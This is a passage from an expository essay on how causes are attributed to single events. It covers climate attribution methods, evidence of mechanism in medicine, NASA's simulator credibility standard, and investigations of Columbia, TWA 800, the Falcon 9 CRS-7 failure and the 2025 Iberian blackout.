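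A similar argument arose in *Juliana v. United States*, in which 21 young people sued the American government over climate change. The climate scientist Kevin Trenberth gave evidence that warming had worsened the thawing permafrost and wildfires near one plaintiff's home in Alaska. John Weyant, the government's expert, objected that Trenberth had not addressed local factors that might also have contributed. Lloyd and Shepherd reply that Trenberth was applying a general finding to an instance of it, which is ordinary deduction, like concluding that an apple is red because every apple in its basket is red.

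A general finding establishes what happened in a particular case with certainty only if it holds in every case. The IPCC had found with high confidence that permafrost was thawing widely, with a major contribution from climate change, but it had only medium confidence that wildfires had become more frequent in northern forests. The inference from these findings to one house is therefore probabilistic, and it is stronger for the permafrost than for the fires. The court dismissed the case on other grounds, so no judge ruled on this inference.

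### Difference-making and mechanism in medicine

Federica Russo and Jon Williamson's *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007) argues that establishing a causal claim normally takes both evidence of *difference-making*, that the effect is more common with the cause than without it, and evidence of a mechanism that could produce the effect. Each makes up for a weakness in the other. A known mechanism makes it less likely that a correlation comes from confounding. Only a comparison of outcomes can show whether a real mechanism is too weak to matter or is cancelled by another.

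The main objection is that doctors have often been right about causes without knowing the mechanism. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis made doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and the death rate among mothers fell from about 18 per cent in April to about 1 per cent in July. He couldn't explain the effect properly, because nobody yet knew that bacteria caused the fever. Many colleagues rejected his conclusion, and women died unnecessarily.

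Defenders of the thesis can reply that it requires only evidence that some mechanism exists, not a full account of it. Semmelweis had a little such evidence, since he thought the doctors were carrying particles from corpses on their hands. But if a large enough effect in a good experiment counts as evidence that some mechanism exists, the second requirement adds almost nothing to the first. The thesis seems more useful as advice about when to be confident than as a rule about when a causal claim is established.

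For the clotting disorder that followed some COVID-19 vaccinations in 2021, the two kinds of evidence arrived separately. The AstraZeneca vaccine used a modified adenovirus, a common kind of virus, to carry its genetic instructions into cells. In March 2021 several European countries suspended it after reports of blood clots, some in the veins that drain the brain. Oddly, the patients also had few platelets, the cells that help blood to clot.

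The statistical signal came first. On 18 March the European Medicines Agency said that doctors had reported 12 cases of the brain clots in people under 50 within two weeks of vaccination, when about 1.35 would have been expected. The agency called a causal link possible but not proven. One reason for caution was that doctors who have read about a side effect are more likely to look for it and report it.

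Researchers described a mechanism within weeks. Doctors already knew of a rare reaction to heparin, an anti-clotting drug, in which patients make antibodies against a protein called platelet factor 4. The antibodies activate platelets, causing clots and using up the platelets. Greinacher and colleagues (2021), in *Thrombotic Thrombocytopenia after ChAdOx1 nCov-19 Vaccination*, found similar antibodies in vaccinated patients who had not taken heparin. Blood serum from 28 patients activated platelets in the laboratory, and blocking the platelets' receptor for antibodies stopped the activation.

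This finding made coincidence a much less likely explanation and gave doctors something to measure. A clot after vaccination could be chance, but a clot with low platelets and these antibodies probably wasn't, so doctors could attribute an individual patient's illness to the vaccine far more confidently. The mechanism also suggested which treatments to try and made a signal from another vaccine easier to interpret. On 13 April, American regulators recommended pausing the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, which also used an adenovirus, after six similar cases in about 6.8 million doses.

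The antibodies couldn't show how common the disorder was. Pottegård and colleagues (2021) estimated this from national health registers in Denmark and Norway, which record hospital diagnoses whether or not a doctor suspects the vaccine. Among about 281,000 people who had received the AstraZeneca vaccine, they found 7 cases of clots in the brain's veins, compared with an expected 0.3, or about 2.5 extra cases per 100,000 vaccinations. By then researchers had good evidence from both the antibodies and the registers, but they still couldn't explain why so few people developed the antibodies.

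Relying on a plausible mechanism without a comparison can be dangerous. After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats, and those who have more are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors gave such patients drugs that suppressed the extra beats, expecting to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, in patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo (Echt et al., 1991).

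The drugs suppressed the extra heartbeats as expected. They also provoked more dangerous disturbances of the heart's rhythm, and doctors could not have predicted from the theory about extra beats how often those disturbances would kill. Similarly, the extra moisture over a warmer Gulf explains why a stalled hurricane drops more rain, but not whether warming also changes how often hurricanes stall.

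## Simulating the system without the cause

Investigators can estimate how often an event would happen without its supposed cause by removing that cause from a simulator. Climate scientists run a simulator many times with today's atmosphere (the *factual ensemble*) and many times with human influence removed (the *counterfactual ensemble*). The share of runs in which the event occurs is called P1 in the factual ensemble and P0 in the counterfactual one. Scientists can check P1 against weather records, but they have to rely much more on the simulator for P0.

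### The European heatwave of 2003

*Human Contribution to the European Heatwave of 2003* (Stott, Stone and Allen, 2004) applied this approach to a single summer. It defined the event as a summer in which the average temperature over much of continental Europe and the Mediterranean was more than 1.6°C above the 1961–1990 mean. Only 2003 had passed that threshold since records began in 1851.

They first compared the region's observed warming with simulations and found that natural influences alone couldn't explain it. Then they used HadCM3, a British climate simulator, to estimate the chance of passing the threshold in the climate of the 1990s, with and without human influence. This gave a range of possible values for the fraction of attributable risk (FAR), with a mean of 0.75, which corresponds to a fourfold increase in risk. Encyclopédie de l'environnement's *Attribution of singular weather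 events to climate change* gives the range as 0.5 to 0.9, or a risk between 2 and 10 times as high. Stott and his colleagues based their main claim on the bottom of that range, concluding that human influence had very likely (a probability above 90 per cent) at least doubled the risk.

The study assumed that warming raised the average summer temperature without making summers more variable, as the IPCC (2007) pointed out, and its result depends on this assumption. Simulations with HadCM3 supported it for the region, but there was some evidence that European summers had become slightly more variable since 1961, and other simulations suggested that drying soil could have this effect. A slow natural variation in the Atlantic may also have contributed to the heat. The study covered a whole season across much of a continent, so its FAR doesn't apply to the hottest week in a particular city.

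### How much depends on P0

The simulations of the 2010 Russian heat wave gave a P1 of 1/33 and a P0 of 1/99. Suppose three simulators all give a P1 of 1/33, which fits the records, but give different values of P0 for the cooler climate. The last column of the table shows how much each simulator must have warmed an average July, calculated from the earlier bell curve for July temperatures, which has a standard deviation of 2.25°C.

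| P0 | Heat waves in 1,000 cooler Julys | Probability ratio | FAR | Warming of an average July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 20 | 1.5 | 0.34 | 0.4°C |
| 1/99 | 10 | 3.0 | 0.67 | 1.0°C |
| 1/200 | 5 | 6.1 | 0.84 | 1.6°C |

All three simulators would pass a test on present-day heat waves. But one attributes a third of the risk to warming and another five-sixths, because their estimates of how much an average July has warmed differ by 1.2°C.

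Chance adds a further error. A P0 of 1/200 means about 5 heat waves in 1,000 runs, and another 1,000 runs could easily contain 2 or 9, which would put the FAR at 0.93 or 0.70. More runs reduce this error, but they don't correct a simulator that warms July by the wrong amount.

### Which simulators to admit

World Weather Attribution now uses many simulators for each event. *Formally combining different lines of evidence in extreme-event attribution* (Otto, Barnes and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure, which the group developed over eight years and more than 50 rapid studies. The researchers fit the same kind of shifting curve to the records and to each simulator's output. They then drop any simulator whose extremes differ too much from the observed ones, either in their statistics or in the weather that produces them.

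They test the extremes because a simulator that gets ordinary weather nearly right can still get rare weather badly wrong. Suppose three simulators have the same average July temperature but standard deviations of 2.0, 2.25 and 2.5°C. The chance of a July at least 1°C above average is then 31, 33 and 34 per cent respectively, and few records are long enough to distinguish these. For a July at least 5.2°C above average, the chances are about 1 in 215, 1 in 96 and 1 in 53. An error of about a tenth in the standard deviation barely changes the probability of ordinary weather but can roughly double or halve that of an extreme.

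Extremes can also involve different physics. In an ordinary summer, some of the sun's energy evaporates water from the soil. Once the soil has dried out, that energy heats the air instead, so a simulator that models soil poorly may do well in most summers but fail in the extreme one being studied. The simpler stand-in networks that some researchers build to explain an AI system can likewise match the system on ordinary inputs but not on unusual ones.

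The screening depends on reliable records. For evaporation in western Ethiopia, the researchers had no direct observations, only reanalyses that differed widely, so passing the test showed little about a simulator's accuracy. A simulator can also pass in one region and fail in a neighboring one. In a study of drought in western Asia, simulators reproduced temperatures well over the flat basin of the Tigris and Euphrates but less well over the mountains of Iran, and the researchers reported high confidence for the basin and medium confidence for Iran.

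Researchers also leave things out of simulators on purpose. Otto and colleagues see this as an advantage, because if a simulator contains no changes in local land use, those changes can't be what made its heat waves more common. But if land use did affect the real heat waves, the simulator's results for them will be wrong, as happens for India when simulators leave out irrigation.

### Combining simulators with records

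The researchers then combine their estimates of the probability ratio, some of which come from records and some from simulators. They work with the logarithm of the ratio because ranges such as "between 2 and 10" are lopsided, and taking logarithms makes them more even.

The researchers first average the estimates from the different data sets. These all describe the same weather, so they share the same chance variation, and adding another data set doesn't reduce the uncertainty it causes. The researchers therefore keep that uncertainty at full size and add the disagreement between the data sets.

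Different simulators produce different random weather, so averaging them does reduce the effect of luck. Let μj be the logarithm of the ratio from simulator j, σj its sampling error, n the number of simulators and s an extra error that allows for flaws in the simulators. Each simulator gets the weight 1/(σj² + s²), and μ is the weighted average. The researchers start with s at zero and raise it, if necessary, until:

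Σ (μj − μ)² / (σj² + s²) = n − 1

The left side compares the spread of the simulators' results with the spread expected by chance. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, s grows and the final range widens. Otherwise, s stays at zero.

In the last step, the researchers combine the estimates from the records and the simulators in two ways. Suppose the records give a ratio of 6, with a range from 1.5 to 24, and the simulators give 2, with a range from 1.4 to 2.8. One method weights each estimate by its precision. The simulators' range is a quarter as wide on the logarithmic scale, so they get 16 times the weight, and the combined ratio is 2.1, with a range of about 1.5 to 3. The other method weights the two estimates equally and gives 3.5, with a range of about 1.7 to 7, so the choice of method matters more here than most choices about the data.

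Otto and colleagues usually prefer weighting by precision. Short records have such wide ranges that an equal average often can't rule out "no effect", which may give people a false sense of security. They accept that the weighted answer can be overconfident, and that researchers have to use judgement to choose between the two. Their examples show how they do so:

- For the three-day rain that flooded the Seine basin in 2016, simulators and records agreed well. The researchers used the weighted answer and reported that warming had raised the probability by at least 40 per cent and had probably more than doubled it.
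- For evaporation in western Ethiopia, both the reanalyses and the simulators disagreed among themselves, so the researchers thought the wider, equally weighted range more reliable.
- For European wind storms, observed winds over land had weakened in a way that the simulators did not reproduce. The researchers published no combined figure.
- For a 2023 heat wave in Madagascar, simulators and records both showed a large increase but differed by orders of magnitude. Some of the estimates were infinite, and two ways of replacing them with finite numbers gave combined ratios of 4,920 and 3,660. The researchers had high confidence in a strong trend and low confidence in the number, and reported only a lower bound.

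Researchers also run the simulators forward into a warmer future. If a past trend reverses in these simulations, something other than warming probably contributed to it. If a trend is weak now but clear later, they describe it as emerging. After the 2022 floods in Pakistan, these simulations and the Clausius–Clapeyron relation supported their conclusion that warming had made the heaviest five days of rain more intense, by up to 50 per cent in some simulators. Neither could support a similar conclusion about the total rainfall over 60 days.

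This flexibility is reasonable, since a fixed formula would have combined the Madagascar figures just as it would the Seine figures. It also lets researchers see both answers before choosing. They should publish both, so that readers can tell how much the conclusion depends on the choice.

### Why agreement can mislead

Agreement among ten simulators is usually weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent ones, because research groups often share code, use similar equations for clouds and check their work against the same records. Suppose the simulators' errors are equally large and half of the variance of each error comes from a flaw they all share. Averaging reduces only the other half. Ten simulators are then equivalent to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8, independent ones, and even a thousand would be equivalent to slightly fewer than two.

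The formula for s makes this worse, because it measures flaws by how much the simulators disagree. If they all leave out the same process, they may still agree closely, in which case s stays at zero and the final range is narrow. Otto and colleagues acknowledge that the true uncertainty can exceed the spread. They try to limit the problem by mixing regional simulators, global ones that simulate the ocean, and others that take sea temperatures from observations. That should help with flaws peculiar to one type, but not with a process missing from all of them. The records sometimes reveal such a flaw, as they did for the wind storms, but they can be too short or too noisy to do so.

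Simulators can match the temperature records for different reasons. Greenhouse gases warm the planet, and aerosols, the fine particles in pollution, mostly cool it. Suppose one simulator gives 1.5°C of greenhouse warming and 0.7°C of aerosol cooling, while another gives 1.0°C and 0.2°C. Both produce 0.8°C of warming, so they match the records equally well. They will also give the same result for a world without human influence. But their estimates of the warming from greenhouse gases alone differ by half a degree.

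### Simulators that learn from data

Most climate simulators calculate the weather from physical laws, which also hold in a cooler climate. Some researchers now use machine learning instead. It takes less computing power and can cover events such as wildfires that are hard to simulate physically, but a program trained on recent weather may not have learned how a cooler climate behaves.

Chou, Zeger and Huynh (2025), in *Validity in machine learning for extreme event attribution*, tested how far such programs agree. They used an existing set of 17,910 days of wildfire in California between 2003 and 2020, including 380 on which a fire grew by more than 10,000 acres. They trained five kinds of program to predict these extreme days from the weather, the land and the dryness of the fuel. Three combine many decision trees, and the other two are versions of logistic regression, an older statistical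 method.

For the counterfactual, they lowered each day's temperature to a pre-industrial level, adjusted the dryness of the air and fuel to match, and left the wind, rain and land unchanged. Each program then gave a probability of extreme growth for the real day and for its cooler version, and these two probabilities are enough to calculate a FAR for that day.

The five programs predicted about equally well. Given one extreme day and one other day, they ranked the extreme day as riskier 86 to 89 per cent of the time. But for one extreme fire day that Chou and colleagues use as an example, the programs' FAR values varied widely. On 42 per cent of the 380 extreme days, the programs disagreed about whether warming had raised or lowered the risk. On a typical day, the highest probability ratio was 1.47 times the lowest.

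Two programs can have the same prediction score but give different probabilities for almost every day, because the score is calculated over many days and each day occurs only once. If one program gives a day a 4 per cent chance of extreme growth and another gives it 8 per cent, that day's outcome can't show which is right.

Over all the days together, warming raised the risk in every program, by a factor between about 1.2 and 1.4. But the 95 per cent interval for the program with the highest estimate ran from 0.85 to 1.59, which includes 1, or no effect. All five programs also used the same lowered temperatures, so their agreement can't show that those temperatures were right.

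Chou and colleagues then looked for a score that identifies programs with accurate attributions. They treated each program's probabilities as the truth, generated artificial fire histories from them, retrained the programs on those histories and measured the error in the overall ratio. The typical error was about 3 per cent. The usual scores for prediction correlated only weakly or moderately with this error (−0.26 and −0.46). A simpler measure, *mean calibration error*, is the gap between the average predicted probability and the share of days on which the event happened. Its correlation with the error was 0.87. If 2.1 per cent of days were extreme and a program predicted 2.4 per cent on average, its mean calibration error would be 0.3 percentage points.

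Calibration is only a partial guide to accuracy. In a further test, the researchers picked the five best versions by each score and recorded the largest error among them. That error was slightly larger when they picked by mean calibration error than when they picked by the Brier skill score, which is higher when individual predictions are closer to what happened. When the programs predicted for a much hotter climate at the end of the century, the correlation between calibration and accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.23.

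Moving to the hotter climate was hard because few of the training days resembled it. A separate program distinguished real days from their pre-industrial copies about 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50, and from their hotter future copies about 85 per cent of the time. Even among the real days, mean calibration error was about 35 times as large in the hottest group as in the coolest.

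Chou and colleagues recommend reporting results from several programs, adding mean calibration error to the usual scores, and using machine learning only when the counterfactual days resemble the training days. They also recommend attributing many events together instead of one at a time. That is sensible, but it doesn't answer the question a court or homeowner usually asks, which is about one fire. They warn that each side in a lawsuit could choose a program that suits it, and that averaging several programs wouldn't prevent this, because each side could choose which ones to average. Their study covers only wildfires in one state, and many of its days belong to the same fires. The programs would probably have disagreed more if the study had included more than five kinds.

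AI weather models, neural networks that forecast the whole atmosphere, could also supply counterfactuals. In some settings they forecast better than physical simulators and cost less to run. Chou and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Jiménez-Esteve and colleagues, who report that such forecasts make it possible to attribute an extreme to human influence before it happens. Speed is an advantage, but forecasting skill is stronger evidence about P1 than about P0. A network could predict next week's heat wave accurately and still respond wrongly when the same forecast starts from cooler, drier air than in its training data.

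### How NASA grades a simulator

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (NASA-STD-7009B, 2024) gives engineers a formal scheme for judging how far to trust a simulator. It contains 43 requirements. NASA developed the standard after the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. Engineers had applied an impact tool well outside the range of its tests.

Assessors first consider how serious a wrong decision would be and how much the decision depends on the simulator. This helps to set the minimum grade for each of eleven factors. Five concern the simulator itself:

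- the source and history of the data behind it
- verification, or whether it does what its designers specified
- validation, or how well it matches the real world for its intended purpose
- technical review of its development
- management of its development

The other six concern a particular use of it:

- whether the simulator is suitable for that use
- the source and history of the inputs
- how well the analysts have described the uncertainty
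- robustness, or whether small changes in the inputs leave the result much the same
- technical review of the analysis
- management of the work

Each factor gets a level from 0 to 4. Validas' *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?* describes level 0 as insufficient evidence. Level 4 for validation requires all the simulator's outputs to compare well with data from the real system across its full operation. *Towards a Credibility Assessment of Models and Simulations*, by Blattnig, Green and colleagues, describes an early version of the scale that already separated the level of rigour a decision requires from the level achieved. Level 2 may be enough for a rough design but far too low for a decision about a crew's safety.

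Averaging the eleven levels would be a mistake. ESRD's *Trustworthiness in Simulation* notes that they are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no fixed distances between them, so a 4 isn't twice as good as a 2. An average would also let excellent paperwork make up for a simulator that nobody has compared with reality. As with the climate grades, a low level doesn't show that a result is wrong.

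A climate simulator would struggle to earn a 4 for validation in an attribution study. NASA defines the *domain of validation* as the range of inputs for which a simulator's results compare well with a suitable reference, such as measurements. Today's climate may lie inside that range. A climate without human influence is at best on the edge of it, because the closest real equivalent is the late nineteenth century, when few places kept good records of extremes. Under the standard, people can use a simulator outside this domain, but they are then extrapolating.

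A low grade should therefore limit what investigators claim. If a simulator has passed good tests on extremes and on past warming, they can publish a fraction of attributable risk (FAR) with a range. If it reproduces the direction of past changes but not their size, a lower bound is safer, as in Madagascar. If it fails on the event in question, they should leave out its number, however many runs produced it, and claim only what the records and the mechanism support.

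## Debris, recordings and reconstruction tests in accident investigations

Investigators of a crash or a blackout, like climate scientists, have only one event to study, but people designed and built the system that failed. Investigators have drawings of the system, usually have recordings from its sensors, and may have debris to examine. They can also try to break another copy of the suspected part in the same way.

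Investigators' confidence in what caused an accident varies a great deal, even when they have debris, recordings and reconstruction tests. After the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, engineers fired foam at a wing panel and made a hole of roughly the expected size, which supported the view that a foam strike had damaged the wing. After the explosion of TWA Flight 800, investigators could not establish what had ignited the fuel.

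### From wreckage to a fault tree

Investigators first secure evidence that would otherwise disappear, such as wreckage, recordings and witnesses' memories. Then they synchronize all the recordings into one timeline. They can already use it to rule out some possible causes, because a cause has to come before its effect and act fast enough to produce it.

Next, investigators draw a fault tree, the kind of diagram that Fischhoff and colleagues tested on people using the example of a car that wouldn't start. The failure is at the top, and the possible causes are below it, joined by "or" or "and". A jug could have cracked from a knock *or* from heat. If heat cracks this kind of glass only where there is already a scratch, the heat branch needs a large temperature difference *and* a scratch. Engineers also use fault trees to calculate risk before anything has failed. If causes joined by "and"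 are independent, engineers multiply their probabilities, so a 10 per cent chance of a scratch and a 20 per cent chance of a large temperature difference give a 2 per cent chance of a crack from heat.

After a failure, investigators use the tree mainly to rule out branches. If they find no scratch on the jug, they can rule out the whole heat branch without knowing how cold the glass was, because that branch requires both conditions. Where causes are joined by "or", they have to exclude each one separately.

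The last cause left on the fault tree may still be wrong, because the tree may omit the real one. By the earlier arithmetic, even careful exclusion can leave the remaining cause less than 50 per cent likely. Investigators therefore look for direct evidence of that cause and, if they can, reproduce the damage.

### Columbia

*Columbia* broke up over Texas on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. At launch 16 days earlier, a block of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. No camera recorded the damage. According to the investigation board's text, published by Spaceflight Now, three tracking sites were positioned to view some of the event. One lost track of the shuttle, one had a badly maintained lens and was out of focus, and the third had a view of only the upper side of the wing.

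While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage with Crater, a formula fitted to earlier impact tests. Those tests had used pieces of up to about 3 cubic inches, while the foam block was about 1,200 cubic inches, or 400 times as large. NASA later warned about this kind of extrapolation in its standard for simulators. Crater predicted deep damage to the heat-resistant tiles. The engineers discounted this because Crater had tended to overestimate damage, but they could not tell from the tests whether it would still do so for a piece 400 times as large.

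Readings from sensors in Columbia's left wing showed that hot gas had entered behind its leading edge, and the pattern of damage on the recovered debris pointed to the area around panel 8. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Working Scenario* (2003) set out what the board and NASA thought had happened, and they revised it together as they developed or disproved theories. The board also published a list of the fault-tree elements it had not managed to close.

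The remaining doubt was whether something as light as foam could break the wing's carbon panels. Engineers in San Antonio tested this by firing foam blocks from a gas gun. In an early test in June 2003, a 1.6-pound block travelling at 768 feet per second damaged the leading edge and shifted a panel by about a tenth of an inch (Los Angeles Times, 2003). In July they fired at panel 8. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) reported that the block weighed 1.68 pounds and hit at 777 feet per second (about 850 kilometres an hour), against a target of 775. It made a hole about 16 inches across. An investigator quoted in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Foam called ‘smoking gun’ in space shuttle disaster* put the real breach at about 10 inches and said the two were "in the same ballpark".

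A sceptic could object that the engineers adjusted the test until something broke. They moved the aim point by about six inches to concentrate the energy, and they used an impact angle of 22 degrees, steeper than at launch, to compensate for the real foam's tumbling. Two blocks travelling at almost the same speed also did very different damage, so the result depends on where the foam lands.

But the total energy on the panel was no higher than in earlier tests, and a separate analysis of the foam's path had supplied the inputs. The panel was also a good stand-in because it came from another shuttle, *Atlantis*. Spaceflight Now reported that the conditions were meant to be average, so the real blow could have been somewhat milder or worse. The single shot shows that foam can make such a hole, which was the point in dispute, though not how likely it is to do so. The film of the strike, the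 sensor data and the debris establish that it did so on this flight. Confidence is high because the test agrees with evidence that the engineers couldn't have adjusted.

### TWA Flight 800

On 17 July 1996 a Boeing 747 flying from New York to Paris exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 people on board. Four years later, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause was an explosion of the centre wing fuel tank, after the mixture of fuel and air inside ignited. The ignition source "could not be determined with certainty", but of the sources investigators evaluated, the Board considered the most likely to be a short circuit outside the tank that let excessive voltage into it through electrical wiring.

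The explosion needed both a flammable vapour and an ignition source, so the fault tree joins them with an AND gate. Investigators could test directly whether the vapour was flammable. Flight tests and laboratory research, summarised in an NTSB presentation, indicated that the vapour in the tank was between 38 and 53°C at the time of the accident. It could have ignited at 36°C, and the pressure of the burning vapour could have broken the tank apart. A tank of the same kind had already exploded on a Philippine Airlines Boeing 737 in 1990.

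For the second part, the source of ignition, investigators had to rely mostly on elimination. The presentation lists lightning, a meteorite, a missile fragment, a small explosive charge, a hot surface and fire spreading through the vent system as "very unlikely" sources. A short circuit remained a candidate partly because the alternatives seemed less likely. Investigators could not determine where in the tank the ignition occurred or how the electrical energy was released there.

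Bernard Loeb, who directed the NTSB's aviation safety office, presented these findings with different degrees of certainty. He called it an "inescapable conclusion" that a fuel explosion had destroyed the aircraft, but according to the journalist Lopez, he said of the short circuit that "we cannot be certain that this occurred". Aerospace Online (2000) reported that he also said the physical evidence showed "irrefutably" that no missile or bomb had brought the aircraft down, although the FBI had found small amounts of explosive residue on some of the wreckage. "Irrefutably" is much stronger than the presentation's "very unlikely" for a missile fragment or a small charge, but the two claims differ in scope. A bomb big enough to destroy an airliner would leave marks on the wreckage that a tiny charge inside a fuel tank might not.

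The NTSB recommended changes even though it had not established the ignition source. It named two contributing factors. One was the design assumption that keeping out ignition sources was enough to prevent tank explosions. The other was that equipment under the tank heated it, with nothing to block the heat or make the vapour non-flammable. Since the explosion needed both vapour and ignition, removing the flammable vapour would protect an aircraft from a spark of any origin.

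### Falcon 9 CRS-7

On 28 June 2015 a Falcon 9 rocket carrying supplies to the International Space Station broke up a little over two minutes after launch. SpaceX's *CRS-7 Investigation Update* (2015) reported that 0.893 seconds passed between the first sign of trouble and the loss of all data. The company's engineers had to match more than 3,000 channels of data to the millisecond.

SpaceX and NASA agreed on most of what happened in that time. In the rocket's upper stage, struts held bottles of helium in place inside a tank of liquid oxygen. A rod end, the steel eye bolt at the end of a strut, broke under the load of the ascent. That strut's bottle was buoyant in the liquid oxygen, so it shot upwards and hit the dome of the tank, which burst.

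An independent NASA team checked this scenario by testing alternatives to it. NASA's *SpaceX CRS-7 Accident Investigation Report* (2018) describes two, both involving a leak into the narrow space around a pipe that carried liquid oxygen through the kerosene tank. In the first, warm kerosene leaked in and heated the oxygen until it erupted like a geyser, but calculations showed that too little heat would get through. In the second, the oxygen itself leaked in and carried heat across from the kerosene. Calculations for this scenario were inconclusive, so engineers built a test version of the pipe, with liquid nitrogen in place of oxygen and a water bath in place of kerosene, and tried 15 combinations of leak and vent size. More heat got through than in the first scenario, but not enough to cause an eruption in under a second.

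The team closed every branch of the fault tree outside the upper stage. Its failure scenario explained all but 9 of the 115 changes in the data during the failure. No rival scenario explained those 9 better, but they are a reason not to call the scenario proven.

The disagreement was about why the rod end broke. SpaceX concluded that a material defect was the "most probable" cause, and believed that the strut, certified for 10,000 pounds of force, had failed at 2,000. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Response to SpaceX's June 2015 Launch Failure* (2016), the company's main evidence came from tests of strut parts from the same purchase order, which found casting defects, materials that did not meet the specification, and bad heat treatment.

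These tests make it more likely that the broken rod end was defective too, but they don't show that it was. NASA thought it equally credible that someone had damaged the part during manufacture, fitted it wrongly or knocked it later, or that another piece of the strut had broken. It had learned, for example, that people stood on flight hardware while assembling it. SpaceX's photographs of the finished stage showed no flaw or damage. They make a large dent less likely, but they are weaker evidence against a hairline crack or a badly seated bolt, and they don't favour a hidden casting defect over other hidden faults.

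NASA also blamed a design error. SpaceX had used an industrial-grade casting at very low temperatures, in a role where its failure could destroy the rocket, without testing it adequately or following the manufacturer's advice on safety margins. A stronger or better-tested part might have survived a defect, a knock or incorrect installation.

A defective batch puts much of the responsibility on a supplier, while a design error puts it on SpaceX. The company's investigation board had 11 SpaceX employees and one official from the Federal Aviation Administration, and only the 11 employees signed its report. After another supply rocket, built by Orbital, exploded in October 2014, the company-led study also blamed a defect, in the machining of an engine. SpaceNews reports that NASA considered a weak engine design and loose debris to be other possible causes. Two cases don't prove that companies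 prefer to blame defects rather than design errors, and a company knows its own rocket best. But a ranking of causes deserves more weight when the people who made it have nothing to gain from it.

Identifying the exact cause matters less when repairs cover every cause that hasn't been ruled out, so SpaceX could fly again without settling the dispute. It stopped using those struts, inspected other hardware and changed its quality control. NASA confirmed that the company and the agency had dealt with every credible cause before the next NASA launch on a Falcon 9, in January 2016.

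### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

A blackout in mainland Spain and Portugal at 12:33 on 28 April 2025 left more than 50 million people without electricity. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened a panel of 49 experts under leaders from Austria and Hungary, whose grids were unaffected. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) explains that the panel published the sequence of events in October 2025, before it began to analyse root causes, and its final report in March 2026. Establishing the timeline first makes it harder to adjust the facts to fit a theory.

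The blackout was the first in Europe caused by excessive voltage. Grid operators control voltage largely through *reactive power*, the power in an alternating-current grid that flows back and forth without doing any work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. In Spain, most renewable plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. A plant that absorbed 20 units while producing 100 megawatts would absorb only 10 units if its output fell to 50, even if the voltage was already rising.

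This created a feedback loop. When a plant cut its output or disconnected, it absorbed less reactive power, which raised the voltage and triggered protective disconnections at other plants. The table combines times from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) with details from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants cut output by about 500 MW, and small wind and solar plants lose another 208 MW |
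| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW starts to disconnect across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

Automatic systems then cut off customers, as designed. But those systems were intended for a shortage of generation, and disconnecting customers can raise the voltage further.

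The panel couldn't establish why some of the plants disconnected before the blackout. Their owners all said they had no fault recordings to hand over. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring, coordination* (2026) reports that Portugal and France delivered their data on time but that collecting it from other companies in Spain was harder. Some clocks also weren't synchronised closely enough to put the fastest events in order. If two plants disconnect a tenth of a second apart and their clocks differ by half a second, nobody can tell which went first or whether one caused the other. In WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April* (2026), Paul McArdle asks how complete the panel's tree of causes can be with these gaps.

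The gaps weaken some findings more than others. The finding that rising voltage drove a chain of disconnections is well supported, because it doesn't depend on the exact order of every trip. Investigators may never know why a particular solar farm disconnected when it did.

The panel declined to name a single root cause, because it found several weaknesses that combined, none of which would have brought down the grid alone:

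- Spain let its main grid run at up to 435 kilovolts in some conditions, while plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age.
- Some plants had protective equipment that disconnected them below the required voltage.
- Several large conventional power stations, which should have helped to control the voltage, often failed to deliver the reactive power expected of them.
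- Operators had to switch on shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, by hand. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of their capacity was in use, and there was no time to connect the rest.
- In the half hour before, operators had calmed two episodes in which power swung back and forth across the grid. Their measures worked but also raised the voltage.

### The objection to root causes

Richard Cook, an American doctor who studied accidents in medicine and other fields, argued that it is a mistake to attribute them to a root cause. He held that complex systems always contain many small flaws, and that safeguards normally stop any single flaw from doing serious harm. A disaster happens when several flaws combine, each of which may be necessary but none of which is sufficient alone. In his view, people single out one as *the* cause because they want something simple to blame.

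Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes a related argument that when investigators trace a chain of events backwards, the point where they stop is partly arbitrary. She adds that accidents can also happen when every component works as designed, because of how the parts interact and how managers and regulators control them.

The Iberian blackout fits both arguments. The emergency systems and the measures against power swings worked as designed. The chain of causes also has no obvious end, so an engineer might stop at the renewable plants' settings and a politician at the regulator. The plants didn't respond to voltage because Spanish rules didn't require it. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) notes that the Spanish grid operator had spotted the problem and was waiting for regulators to approve a new requirement.

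Some official definitions allow an accident to have several root causes. NASA defines a root cause as one of "typically multiple factors" whose removal or change would have prevented the outcome, so one accident can have a dozen. Much of the dispute is then about whether to call any one factor "the" root cause.

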